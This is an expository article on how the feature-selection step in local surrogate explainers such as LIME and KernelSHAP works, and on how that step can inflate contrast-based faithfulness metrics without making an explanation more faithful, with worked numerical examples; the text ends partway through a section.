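# Feature selection in local surrogate explanations and the gaming of contrast-based faithfulness metrics

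## What does the feature-selection step of a local surrogate explainer do?

A machine-learning model is a black box when the people who rely on it can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between. Explanation methods try to make its individual predictions intelligible. Many of them score each input feature (a word in a text, a patch of an image, a column in a table) for its influence on one prediction, and the set of scores is called a feature attribution. A local surrogate explainer feeds the black box altered copies of a single input, fits a simple model to the outputs, and reads the scores off the simple model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known explainer of this type, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted 21,343 papers that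 had cited it by January 2025.

Surrogate explainers often keep only a few features, because people can read a list of six words more easily than a list of three hundred. The feature-selection step determines which features may have a non-zero score. Researchers then test whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the black box behaves. Many of their metrics contrast two groups of features, for instance by comparing how far the prediction falls when they remove the selected features with how far it falls when they remove the rest. Because the selection step determines which features belong to each group, it can raise the metric's score, in some cases without bringing the explanation any closer to the black box. No published experiment appears to have isolated how LASSO, a popular selection technique, affects such scores, so much of the argument has to start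 from how the procedure works.

Local surrogate explanations can reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy does not. In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. But LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

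### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes a broad family of explainers, including LIME, by two design choices: how the method removes a feature from the black box's input, and how it summarizes the resulting predictions as one score per feature. Most models need a value for every input, so the method removes a feature by replacing its value. The removal operator is the rule for choosing the replacement, which may be a fixed baseline value, a value drawn from the data at large, or a value drawn to be plausible given the remaining features. LIME summarizes the predictions with a weighted regression.

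LIME first recodes the input $x$ as a list of on/off switches $x'$, one for each component that a person could recognise. Each switch records whether a word is present in a text, or whether a super-pixel (a contiguous patch of similar pixels) is visible in an image. The black box $f$ may work on much less readable features, such as word embeddings, so LIME translates between the two representations.

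Next, LIME draws a sample of perturbations, which are copies of the input with some components switched off. It picks at random how many components to switch off and then which ones. For each perturbation $z'$, it rebuilds the corresponding text or image $z$ and records the black box's output $f(z)$. In the paper, switching off a super-pixel greys it out.

The explanation should describe the black box near the input, so each perturbation gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original:

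$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

Here $D$ is a distance, such as cosine distance for text, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows. In the LIME software, the default kernel for text gives a weight of about 0.50 to a copy that keeps half of the distinct words, and about 0.02 to a copy that keeps a tenth of them.

LIME then looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

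$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

The sum measures how badly $g$ imitates the black box in the neighbourhood, and the term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues let $g$ be a linear model with one weight per switch, and they set $\Omega$ to zero for models with at most $K$ non-zero weights and to infinity for all others. Minimizing the objective therefore means finding the best linear imitation that uses at most $K$ features.

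Solving that problem by brute force is infeasible at realistic sizes, because a text with 100 distinct words contains about 17 trillion sets of ten. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore approximate the answer with a two-stage procedure called K-LASSO. LASSO picks $K$ features, and an ordinary least-squares regression on those features alone then sets their weights. The features with non-zero weights form the support of the explanation. Without the selection step, LIME would fit weights for all the features and produce a dense explanation.

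Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of this construction. Switching super-pixels on and off cannot explain a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", because the tone belongs to the whole picture. If the black box is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no sparse linear model that is faithful to it. They suggest estimating how well the linear model fits on the perturbations and showing that estimate to the user.

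### How LASSO picks features, and why the refit changes their weights

LASSO is linear regression with a charge on the size of the coefficients. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, write its objective as

$$\min_{\beta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_{j=1}^{p}x_{ij}\beta_j\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|$$

In LIME, $y_i$ is the black box's output on perturbation $i$, and $x_{ij}$ records whether feature $j$ was switched on. LIME applies the proximity weights by multiplying each row of the data by the square root of its weight. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on the coefficients.

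The effect is visible in a toy example where a review has four distinct words, "superb", "moving", "slow" and "film". The black box's probability of a positive verdict is 0.30, plus 0.40 if "superb" is present, plus 0.20 for "moving", minus 0.12 for "slow" and plus 0.04 for "film". The explainer queries all 16 on/off combinations of the words and weights them equally. The four on/off columns are then uncorrelated, so the objective splits into a separate problem for each word, and LASSO moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by $\lambda/8$, stopping at zero.

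| Penalty λ | superb | moving | slow | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are exact because the penalty grows at a constant rate, even near zero. Moving the coefficient of "film" slightly away from zero reduces the squared error at a rate of $8\times0.04=0.32$ per unit but increases the penalty by $\lambda$ per unit. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.32, the coefficient stays at zero. Ridge regression, a similar method, penalises the squares of the coefficients, so its penalty is almost zero for a very small coefficient. It shrinks weights but rarely makes any of them exactly zero.

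The explainer can find a support of size $K$ without guessing $\lambda$ by using least angle regression, which computes the LASSO path, the solutions for all values of $\lambda$, in one pass. As Zhou and colleagues describe it, the algorithm starts with every coefficient at zero and finds the feature most correlated with the output. It raises that feature's coefficient until a second feature is equally correlated with what remains unexplained, then moves both coefficients together until a third feature matches them, and continues in the same way. If a coefficient returns to zero, its feature leaves the active set. In the toy review, "superb" enters first, followed by "moving", "slow" and "film", so with $K=2$ the explainer keeps "superb" and "moving". Because the perturbations are random, the order of entry can differ between runs, and S-LIME aims to reduce this instability.

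The surviving weights are too small at this stage. At $\lambda=1.2$, the weight of "superb" on the path is five times that of "moving", although its real influence is only twice as large. The least-squares refit in K-LASSO drops the penalty and restores the weights to 0.40 for "superb" and 0.20 for "moving".

The refit recovers the true weights in that example only because the columns are uncorrelated. LIME's sampling scheme for text produces correlated columns. It first draws the number of words to delete and then the words, so if one word is missing, the others are more likely to be missing too. The correlation between two columns works out to about one third for long texts, before the proximity weights change it. With a correlation of exactly one third among the four columns, the refit would give "superb" 0.38 and "moving" 0.18. Each weight includes a quarter of the two dropped words'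 combined effect of −0.08. A refitted weight therefore includes the kept feature's own effect and part of the effects of any dropped features correlated with it.

Selection can also worsen the surrogate's fit to the black box. On the perturbations used for fitting, a dense least-squares surrogate always matches the black box at least as closely as a sparse one that uses a subset of its features. In the uncorrelated version of the toy review, the four-word model accounts for all of the variance in the black box's output, the two-word model for about 93%, and "superb" alone for about 74%. A sparse model may still predict fresh perturbations better if the dropped weights were mostly noise.

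### What the LIME software actually runs

Zhou and colleagues write that LASSO "is often the default solver for LIME". This fairly describes the 2016 paper, but the public LIME package behaves differently. Its source code contains five settings for the selection step.

| Setting | How the package picks the support |
|---|---|
| `none` | Keeps every feature and ignores the requested number |
| `forward_selection` | Starts with no features and keeps adding the one that most improves the weighted fit |
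| `highest_weights` | Fits one ridge regression to all features and keeps those with the largest absolute product of coefficient and feature value |
| `lasso_path` | Computes the LASSO path and walks back from its least-penalised end to the first support within the requested number |
| `auto` | Runs `forward_selection` for a request of six features or fewer, and `highest_weights` otherwise |

The default feature-selection method is `auto`, which never calls LASSO. A user who wants the published procedure has to select `lasso_path` explicitly. The R version has the same rule, according to R-universe's *Package 'lime'*.

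`auto` uses forward selection when six or fewer features are requested and `highest_weights` when more are requested, regardless of the input's length. The switch probably saves computation, since forward selection tries every remaining feature in every round. Selecting six words out of 100 takes 585 regressions and selecting ten takes 955, while `highest_weights` needs only one. All three selection methods keep the same words when the columns are uncorrelated, as in the toy review, but they can keep different words when columns are correlated. Forward selection and the LASSO path may admit a word early because of the influence of other words that tend to be removed with it, whereas `highest_weights` ranks the words after fitting them all jointly.

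The package also differs from the paper in how it computes the final weights. After selecting features, it fits a ridge regression with a penalty of 1 instead of plain least squares. For the toy review, with 16 perturbations, that penalty would cut the refitted weights by a fifth, to 0.32 and 0.16. A text explanation usually draws 5,000 perturbations, which would reduce the shrinkage to about 0.1% if all of them had full weight. Low proximity weights make the shrinkage larger. Users can supply their own regression model for this last stage, including one with a penalty that sets the weights of more features to zero.

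The number of features the explainer keeps by default depends on the type of data. It is ten for text and, according to the LIME documentation, ten for tables too. For images it is 100,000, which exceeds any plausible number of super-pixels, so an image explanation with default settings includes all of them. The function that draws the picture then highlights, by default, up to five super-pixels with positive weights. Two people can therefore both report "LIME with five features" when one asked the explainer to fit five and the other fitted all of them and displayed five. The two procedures can produce different weights and even select different features.

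Selection runs separately for each class. Ribeiro and colleagues state in a footnote that they explain each class on its own, with $f(x)$ as the predicted probability of that class. The code likewise draws one set of perturbations, then repeats the selection and the final fit for each requested class, using that class's probabilities. With two classes, the selected features are the same and only the signs of the weights change, because the two probabilities sum to one. With three or more classes, the selected features can differ, and a word with a large weight for one class may be absent from the explanation of another. By default, the text and table explainers explain the class with index 1, the second in the list, whether or not the model predicted it.

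### The LASSO option in KernelSHAP

LASSO does have a regular place in another widely used explainer. SHAP is a family of methods built on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Lin and colleagues give the Shapley value of feature $i$ among $d$ features as

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl(f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\bigr)$$

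where $f(x_S)$ is the prediction when the black box has only the features in $S$. In words, the formula averages how much the prediction changes when feature $i$ joins a group of other features, with every group size counting equally. The number of groups doubles with each extra feature. KernelSHAP avoids the full enumeration by sampling groups and estimating the values with a specially weighted linear regression, which makes it a local surrogate explainer in the same sense as LIME.

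The regression's selection step is called `l1_reg`, and the SHAP documentation lists four current ways to set it. `num_features(k)` keeps a fixed number of top features. `aic` and `bic` set the strength of the penalty using a statistical criterion, and a plain number sets it directly. The documentation describes the estimate as based on a "debiased lasso". This is the idea behind K-LASSO's refit, which uses the penalty to choose features and then estimates their values without its shrinkage.

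Since version 0.47.0, SHAP's default has been `num_features(10)`, which selects ten features. The older default, `auto`, applied the `aic` rule when the sampled groups covered less than 20% of all possible ones and otherwise did no selection. With the default number of samples (twice the number of features plus 2,048), `auto` gave a dense result for up to 13 features and applied selection for 14 or more. The switch to ten features had been planned for version 0.29, according to a warning from an old copy of SHAP shown in a tutorial for the Contextual AI library.

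The Shapley values for one prediction must add up to the gap between that prediction and the average prediction on background data. When selection applies a fixed limit of ten features and sets the other scores to zero, the ten remaining scores must add up to the whole gap. In the toy review, if the starting point is the prediction with all four words missing, the gap is $0.82-0.30=0.52$, and the four Shapley values are the four word effects. If KernelSHAP kept only "superb" and "moving", their scores would have to sum to 0.52 instead of their true 0.60, and the regression would give them 0.36 and 0.16. The output would still satisfy the sum rule, so a user who checked only the total would see nothing unusual.

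### Who chooses these settings

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed K-LASSO for LIME, used the same $K$ for every input within an experiment, and left comparing different values of $K$ to future work. Software developers then choose defaults, which may differ from the paper's settings. Defaults can also differ between libraries' versions of LIME. Xplique's version, for example, defaults to a ridge regression with a penalty of 2.

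*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase et al., 2021) compares LIME with several other explainers, including some that search directly for feature sets with high scores. According to the supplement, Hase and colleagues ran LIME with the package's default `auto` setting. They describe this setting as forward selection for up to six features and ridge regression with a top-$k$ cut above that, which matches the code. LIME therefore used no LASSO in their comparison. Features were also selected a second time, outside the explainer. Hase and colleagues used 996 queries to the black box for each LIME explanation and four more for the metric, one for each of four sparsity levels. The explainer fits the weights once, and the number of top-ranked features that count as selected is set during evaluation.

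The user can change nearly every setting, including the selection mode, the number of features, the number of perturbations, the width of the neighbourhood, the regression model and the class to explain. If someone plots a faithfulness score against the number of features by rerunning LIME with `auto` at every size from one to ten, the selection algorithm changes between six and seven features, and a jump in the curve there may come from the switch. With KernelSHAP, the version matters as much as the settings, because the same script can return a dense explanation of a 13-feature model before version 0.47.0 and an explanation with at most ten features after it.

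## What do contrast-based faithfulness metrics measure?

The settings of a surrogate explainer can change which features have non-zero weights, how the features rank, and how large their weights are. The effect on a faithfulness metric depends on which of these the metric uses. For example, changing two weights from 0.40 and 0.20 to 0.32 and 0.16 doesn't change the score if the metric uses only the order of the features, but it may if the metric uses the sizes of the weights.

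"Contrast-based" is a convenient label for metrics whose score is a difference or ratio between two conditions, such as two sets of features, two classes or two models. It is not an established category, and surveys usually group metrics in other ways. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups. Their "guided perturbation fidelity" group has 75 references, while "output contrastivity" has five. They found no universally accepted way to quantify fidelity, their word for faithfulness, and few metrics with a clear threshold for a good score.

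### Selected features against the rest

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. They called such a selection of text a rationale. A rationale can look convincing to a person even if the model never relied on it, so they proposed two metrics that test its influence on the prediction. Let $S$ be the selected features, $x_{\setminus S}$ the input without them, $x_S$ the input with only them, and $f$ the probability of the class that the model originally predicted. Then

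$$\text{comprehensiveness}(S)=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(S)=f(x)-f(x_S)$$

High comprehensiveness means the prediction depended on the selected features. Low sufficiency is the better result, despite the name, because it means the selected features alone support the prediction almost as well as the full input does. DeYoung and colleagues call the input without its rationale a "contrast example". They offered the metrics as a simple starting point and described how to measure faithfulness as an open question.

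Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024), in *BEExAI*, adapted both metrics to tables and replaced removed values with zero, reasoning that this tends to bring a neural network's prediction close to zero. They also list the mean, the median, random draws, and values from a row with a different label as alternatives. Each choice can give a different $f(x_{\setminus S})$ for the same explanation, and therefore a different score.

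Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives a single contrast:

$$\text{contrast}(S)=f(x_S)-f(x_{\setminus S})$$

The original prediction cancels out, leaving a comparison between the model's output on the selected features and its output on everything else.

Suppose a model adds up the contributions of six features, 4, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, and treats a removed feature as zero. Its output is $f(x)=7$. If an explanation selects the first two features, removing them leaves $2+1-1-2=0$, so the output falls by 7. Keeping only those two leaves $4+3=7$, so the output does not fall. Comprehensiveness is 7, sufficiency is 0, and the contrast is 7.

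The sufficiency is 0 because the contributions of the other four features cancel, so it doesn't show that those features are irrelevant. Removing only the last feature would raise the output from 7 to 9.

For a single selection $S$, these metrics depend only on which features it contains, not on their scores. An explanation that gives the first two features scores of 100 and 99 gets the same contrast as one that gives them their true contributions. When an explainer scores every feature, the evaluator has to choose a cut-off, usually the top $k$. DeYoung and colleagues also average the metrics over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words, so a change in ranking matters if it moves a feature across one of those cut-offs.

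The contrast also depends on how the evaluator ranks the features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes comprehensiveness as removing the features with the largest attributions by magnitude, but an evaluator can also rank them by signed value. In the exactly correct explanation of the six-feature model, the top four attributions by signed value are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and their contrast is $10-(-3)=13$. The top four by magnitude can be 4, 3, 2 and −2, whose contrast is only 7.

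Some versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency use the continuous scores instead of a cut-off. The sizes of the scores then matter, so two explainers may preserve different amounts of the input. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), such metrics may unfairly penalise an explainer for how it distributes its scores. The paper's versions adjust for the information that each explainer's scores would be expected to destroy.

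### Adding noise instead of removing features

Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explanations of models that use tables, measure smaller changes. Their prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds a little Gaussian noise to the top $k$ features and holds the others constant. The prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU) adds the noise to the others and holds the top $k$ constant. Both average the absolute change in the prediction:

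$$\text{PGI}_k=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x)-f(x')\bigr|,\quad \text{with noise on the top } k$$

$$\text{PGU}_k=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x)-f(x')\bigr|,\quad \text{with noise on the rest}$$

A good explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. At a single $k$, the metrics depend only on which features are selected. Agarwal and colleagues report the area under each curve over all values of $k$, so their published scores depend on the whole ranking but not on the sizes of the attributions.

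Adding noise can reveal influences that cancel when features are removed. Suppose that every feature in the six-feature model has the value 1 and a contribution equal to its coefficient. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.1 and $k=2$, PGI is about 0.40 and PGU is about 0.25. Sufficiency was zero for the same selection because the contributions of the other four features cancel exactly when all four are removed together, but the effects of random noise on those features rarely cancel.

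Agarwal and colleagues also compared PGI and PGU with a known answer. They explained logistic regression models, whose coefficients served as the ground truth. On the Adult Income dataset, the scores were as follows:

| Explainer | Rank agreement with the coefficients | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.000 | 0.124 | 0.065 |
| LIME | 0.875 | 0.126 | 0.063 |
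| Random scores | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.130 |

Rank agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that appear in the same position in both rankings, summarised over all values of $k$. Integrated Gradients, which computes attributions from the model's gradients, matched the coefficients perfectly, yet LIME did slightly better on both prediction gaps. The margin is only 0.002 and may be noise, but the standard errors, rounded to 0.00, are too coarse to tell. The margin could also arise if the perturbations move some features further than others, because a perturbation's effect depends on its size as well as the coefficient. PGI and PGU separated both explainers from random scores but did not give the better scores to the one that matched the coefficients more closely.

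### Removing features in opposite orders

An evaluator can also remove features one after another and plot the model's output. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly when the most important features go first and slowly when the least important go first. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) scores the difference between the areas under the two curves:

$$\text{area between curves}=\text{AUC}_{\text{least important first}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{most important first}}$$

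A random ranking should score close to zero, because two random orders produce the same curve on average. For the six-feature model, with the features ranked by signed contribution, the outputs are:

| Features removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7 | 3 | 0 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 0 |
| Least important first | 7 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

With the horizontal axis scaled from 0 to 1, the area between the curves is about 7.2.

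Two related metrics are deletion, which removes features from the input starting with the most important, and insertion, which restores them in the same order to an empty or blurred input. *Learn to Rank* (2026) measures faithfulness by the difference between insertion and deletion, alongside the difference between the two removal orders. These two differences can be equal. Restoring the top two of six features produces the same input as removing the bottom four, so the insertion curve is the least-important-first curve in reverse and has the same area. This holds only if both curves track the same output, cover the whole input and use the same removal operator. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) sets deleted pixels to zero but starts insertion from a blurred image, so the equality does not hold. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* stops after removing 20% of the input,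 so its score does not measure how the two orders compare beyond that point.

These curves need an order for all the features they remove, but a sparse explanation ranks only the features it keeps. If LIME keeps ten of 100 words, the other 90 tie at zero. The least-important-first curve then starts by removing these tied words in an order set by the evaluator's tie-breaking rule, such as going by position in the text.

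### One class against another

Contrastivity measures how much an explainer's scores differ between classes. Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics for Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI*, quantify it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

$$KL(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}P(i)\log\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

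$P(i)$ is the importance of word $i$ for one class, and $Q(i)$ is its importance for the other. The score is zero if the two distributions match and grows as they become more different. Mersha and colleagues tested LIME and four other explainers on five language models, using film reviews and tweets. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction backwards through a network's layers, did best on contrastivity.

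This metric uses the sizes of the scores, which must form a probability distribution, with no negative values and a sum of one. LIME's weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so the evaluator has to convert them. The choice of conversion can determine the result when there are only two classes, because LIME's weights for them differ only in sign. If the evaluator takes absolute values, $P$ and $Q$ are identical and the divergence is zero. If the evaluator keeps only the positive weights, $P$ and $Q$ have no words in common and the divergence is infinite.

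Software can avoid the infinity by replacing each zero with a small constant, but the score then depends on the constant. Suppose LIME's weights for one class are the contributions in the six-feature model, and its weights for the other class are the negatives of those contributions. Keeping only the positive weights gives a divergence of about 5.6 with a constant of 0.001 and about 12.5 with a constant of 0.000001, but neither number adds any information about the model.

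Contrastivity also doesn't check explanations directly against the black box. Dembinsky and colleagues place output contrastivity among the metrics that observe a model without altering its input. The KL formula needs no further predictions once the explainer has produced its scores. An explainer that drew random scores separately for each class would therefore get a positive divergence, while a faithful explainer could get a low one if the model used the same words to decide between two classes. High contrastivity shows that an explainer distinguishes the classes, but not that it distinguishes them the way the model does.

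### One model against another

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a benchmark called BAM that let them control what a model used. They pasted objects, such as dogs and backpacks, into photographs of scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They made 1,000 images for each pairing of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, or 100,000 in total. They trained one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object classifier's accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes, while the scene classifier lost no accuracy.

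Yang and Kim measured how much an explainer's scores for the objects differ between the two classifiers. They rejected the simplest test, which would check whether the explainer gives the objects low scores when it explains the scene classifier, because an explainer that gave every pixel a score of zero would appear to do well. Explainers may also use different scales, so a lower score need not mean a better explanation.

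They first rescale each map of attributions to run from 0 to 1 and average the scores of the pixels in the object's region. They then average that number over the correctly classified images to obtain $G_c(f,X)$, where $c$ stands for the region. The model contrast score is

$$\text{MCS}=G_c(f_1,X)-G_c(f_2,X)$$

where the region matters more to model $f_1$ than to model $f_2$. In the main test, $f_1$ is the object classifier and $f_2$ is the scene classifier. If an explainer gives the objects an average of 0.6 for the first and 0.2 for the second, it scores 0.4. The all-zero explainer gives them zero for both and scores 0, so it no longer benefits from being uninformative.

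Yang and Kim also tested smaller differences in importance. They trained ten scene classifiers and varied how many scene classes had a dog in every photograph, from one class for the first classifier to all ten for the last. As more classes contained the dog, removing it generally reduced accuracy less, because the dog was less useful for telling the classes apart. A good explainer should therefore give it a lower score.

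The model contrast score averages the sizes of the attributions over the object's region, which particularly affects sparse explanations. If an explainer highlights a tenth of the object's pixels at full strength and sets the rest to zero, the region's average is only 0.1. The contrast score then cannot exceed 0.1, even if every highlighted pixel is essential to the object classifier and the explainer highlights none for the scene classifier. Sparsity can therefore lower the score for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. Yang and Kim tested several gradient-based explainers but not LIME, so their results do not show how large this effect is for local surrogates.

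The table below lists the part of the explanation that each metric uses.

| Metric | Comparison | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, one cut-off | The full input against the input without, or with only, the selected features | The selected set |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, several cut-offs | The same comparison for selections of different sizes | The ranking around the cut-offs |
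| PGI and PGU, over all $k$ | Noise on the top features against noise on the rest | The ranking |
| Area between deletion curves | Removal in opposite orders | The ranking |
| KL contrastivity | Scores for two classes | The sizes of the scores |
| Model contrast score | Scores for one region under two models | The sizes of the rescaled scores |

K-LASSO's refit can therefore affect KL contrastivity even if the order of the features stays the same. If the refit changes the order, it can also affect the metrics that use only a set or a ranking.

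### Why the metrics prefer different explanations

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that two metrics can use the same part of an explanation and still disagree. They describe a metric by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They rewrite eight existing metrics in these terms and sort them by the claim each one tests.

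Comprehensiveness and PGI test whether disturbing the selected features changes the output. Sufficiency tests whether the selected features alone are enough to produce the output, and PGU tests whether disturbing the other features leaves it unchanged. Explanation infidelity tests how well the attributions predict how much the output will change. It averages the squared error of those predictions, so lower values are better.

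Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four features and an output of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three explanations of the model by selecting the two highest-scoring features from each. The last column below is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Contrast |
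|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 | −5 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 | 5 |

Each of the three published metrics ranks a different explanation best. The contrast ranks the explanations in the opposite order to infidelity. It gives the lowest score to the explanation that exactly predicts the effect of each single removal, and the highest to one whose top two features leave out feature 1, even though removing that feature alone takes away 12 of the model's 20 points.

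Interactions between the features make this possible. Features 1 and 2 produce an output of only 1 by themselves, while features 3 and 4 produce 6. Without interactions, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would agree. In the additive six-feature model, they always sum to $f(x)=7$, so any selection that improves one improves the other by the same amount. The choice of metric can matter more when a black box relies more on interactions.

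Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement, not a single quantity that some of the metrics measure badly. It requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but a list of features does not specify what is being claimed. The list could mean that the prediction depends on those features or that they are enough to produce it. Numerical scores could predict how the output will change, rank the features, or just select the top few.

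This explains the disagreement in the four-feature example, where the evaluator can compute every quantity exactly and there is no measurement error. A metric may still be a poor test of its own claim. Shanklin and colleagues treat reliability as a separate question and leave open whether the choice of removal operator is part of the claim or the measurement. Some tests are also too easy for certain explainers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a metric that checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the output from a reference input, and notes that explainers designed to satisfy this rule pass trivially. KernelSHAP would pass even with only ten features.

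Shanklin and colleagues argue that the right metric depends on what people will use the explanation for. Their main example is the notice a US lender must send when it refuses credit, which has to state the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with Shapley values, which divide the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among the factors. Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure ranks notices of a fixed length by how strongly the score moves towards approval as more of the named factors switch to the reference profile's values, across many combinations of factors. Comprehensiveness would switch only the named factors, all at once, so it could rank a different notice first.

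An applicant might want to know whether the refusal depended on the stated reasons, or whether those reasons alone would have been enough for a refusal. Comprehensiveness bears on the first question and sufficiency on the second. If a lender reported only the difference between the two scores, a notice that did well on both could get the same result as one that did very well on comprehensiveness and poorly on sufficiency.

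## How can feature selection raise a contrast score without improving the explanation?

A metric score is inflated when it rises without the explanation matching the black box more closely. The selection step can inflate a contrast by deleting small scores, by choosing different features for different classes, by changing how many features count as selected, or by choosing features on the same perturbations later used to measure the fit. The worked examples that follow are derivations rather than experimental results, and they use black boxes simple enough to check whether the explanation improved. Published measurements cover only parts of the argument, mainly the number of selected features and the reuse of perturbations.

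### Deleting small scores

Suppose a black box adds up the effects of six features. Two relevant features have effects of 0.5 and 0.3, the other four have effects of 0.05 each, and a dense explanation uses these effects as its scores. An evaluator divides the total score of the two relevant features by the total score of the other four, which gives $0.8/0.2=4$. If the explainer keeps only the two relevant features, the denominator falls to zero and the ratio becomes infinite, even though the scores of those two features haven't changed.

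Feature selection has made the explanation slightly worse. If the perturbations switch each feature on independently half the time, the dense explanation accounts for all the variance in the black box's output, while the two-feature explanation accounts for about 97%.

The ratio also rises when the explainer drops only some of the small scores, to about 5.3 with five features, 8 with four and 16 with three. Evaluation software may add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of one in a million, the two-feature explanation would score about 800,000, a number that depends almost entirely on the constant. A difference is less sensitive than a ratio. Here it would rise from $0.8-0.2=0.6$ to 0.8, or to 1.0 if the evaluator rescales the remaining scores to sum to one.

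LASSO can raise the ratio before it sets any score to zero. When the columns are uncorrelated, it moves every score towards zero by the same amount, which removes a larger share of the small scores. A shift of 0.04 changes the six scores to 0.46, 0.26 and four of 0.01, and the ratio rises from 4 to 18. K-LASSO's refit restores the size of the surviving scores, but it doesn't bring back the features LASSO dropped.

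Feature selection can also raise Yang and Kim's model contrast score. Suppose the pasted object covers two super-pixels of equal size. For the object classifier, the explainer gives them 1.0 and 0.2, an average of 0.6. For the scene classifier, it gives them 0.2 each and gives two background patches higher scores. The contrast is $0.6-0.2=0.4$. Now suppose the explainer keeps only the top two super-pixels for each classifier and sets the rest to zero. The object classifier's explanation keeps both parts of the object if no background patch scores above 0.2. The scene classifier's explanation keeps neither, so the contrast rises to $0.6-0=0.6$.

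Keeping a single super-pixel would give $0.5-0=0.5$, because the object classifier's explanation would also lose part of the object. The contrast rises only when selection lowers the object's average more for the scene classifier than for the object classifier.

The evaluator can't determine from the score whether the original 0.2 was a mistake. Yang and Kim controlled how much the object mattered to one classifier relative to the other, because they did not know its absolute importance to either. Removing the object raised the scene classifier's confidence for most of the images that it classified correctly. An explanation that gives the object a score of zero may therefore leave out a real influence and still get a higher contrast.

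Yang and Kim acknowledge that their metrics test only for false positives, meaning high scores for features that matter less. Another of those metrics, the input dependence rate, counts the images in which a region gets a lower score with the object pasted in than without it. Heavy selection could lower this metric, because an explainer that gives the region zero both times produces a tie and fails on that image.

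### Choosing different features for each class

LIME selects words separately for each class, so two classes that rely on the same words can get explanations with few words in common. Suppose four words have importance shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for one class, and 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 for another. The explainer keeps the top $K$ words for each class and rescales their shares to sum to one. The KL divergence between the two classes then depends on $K$ as follows.

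| Words kept for each class | Words in common | KL divergence | KL divergence with zeros replaced by 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2 | Infinite | 2.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | Infinite | 13.8 |

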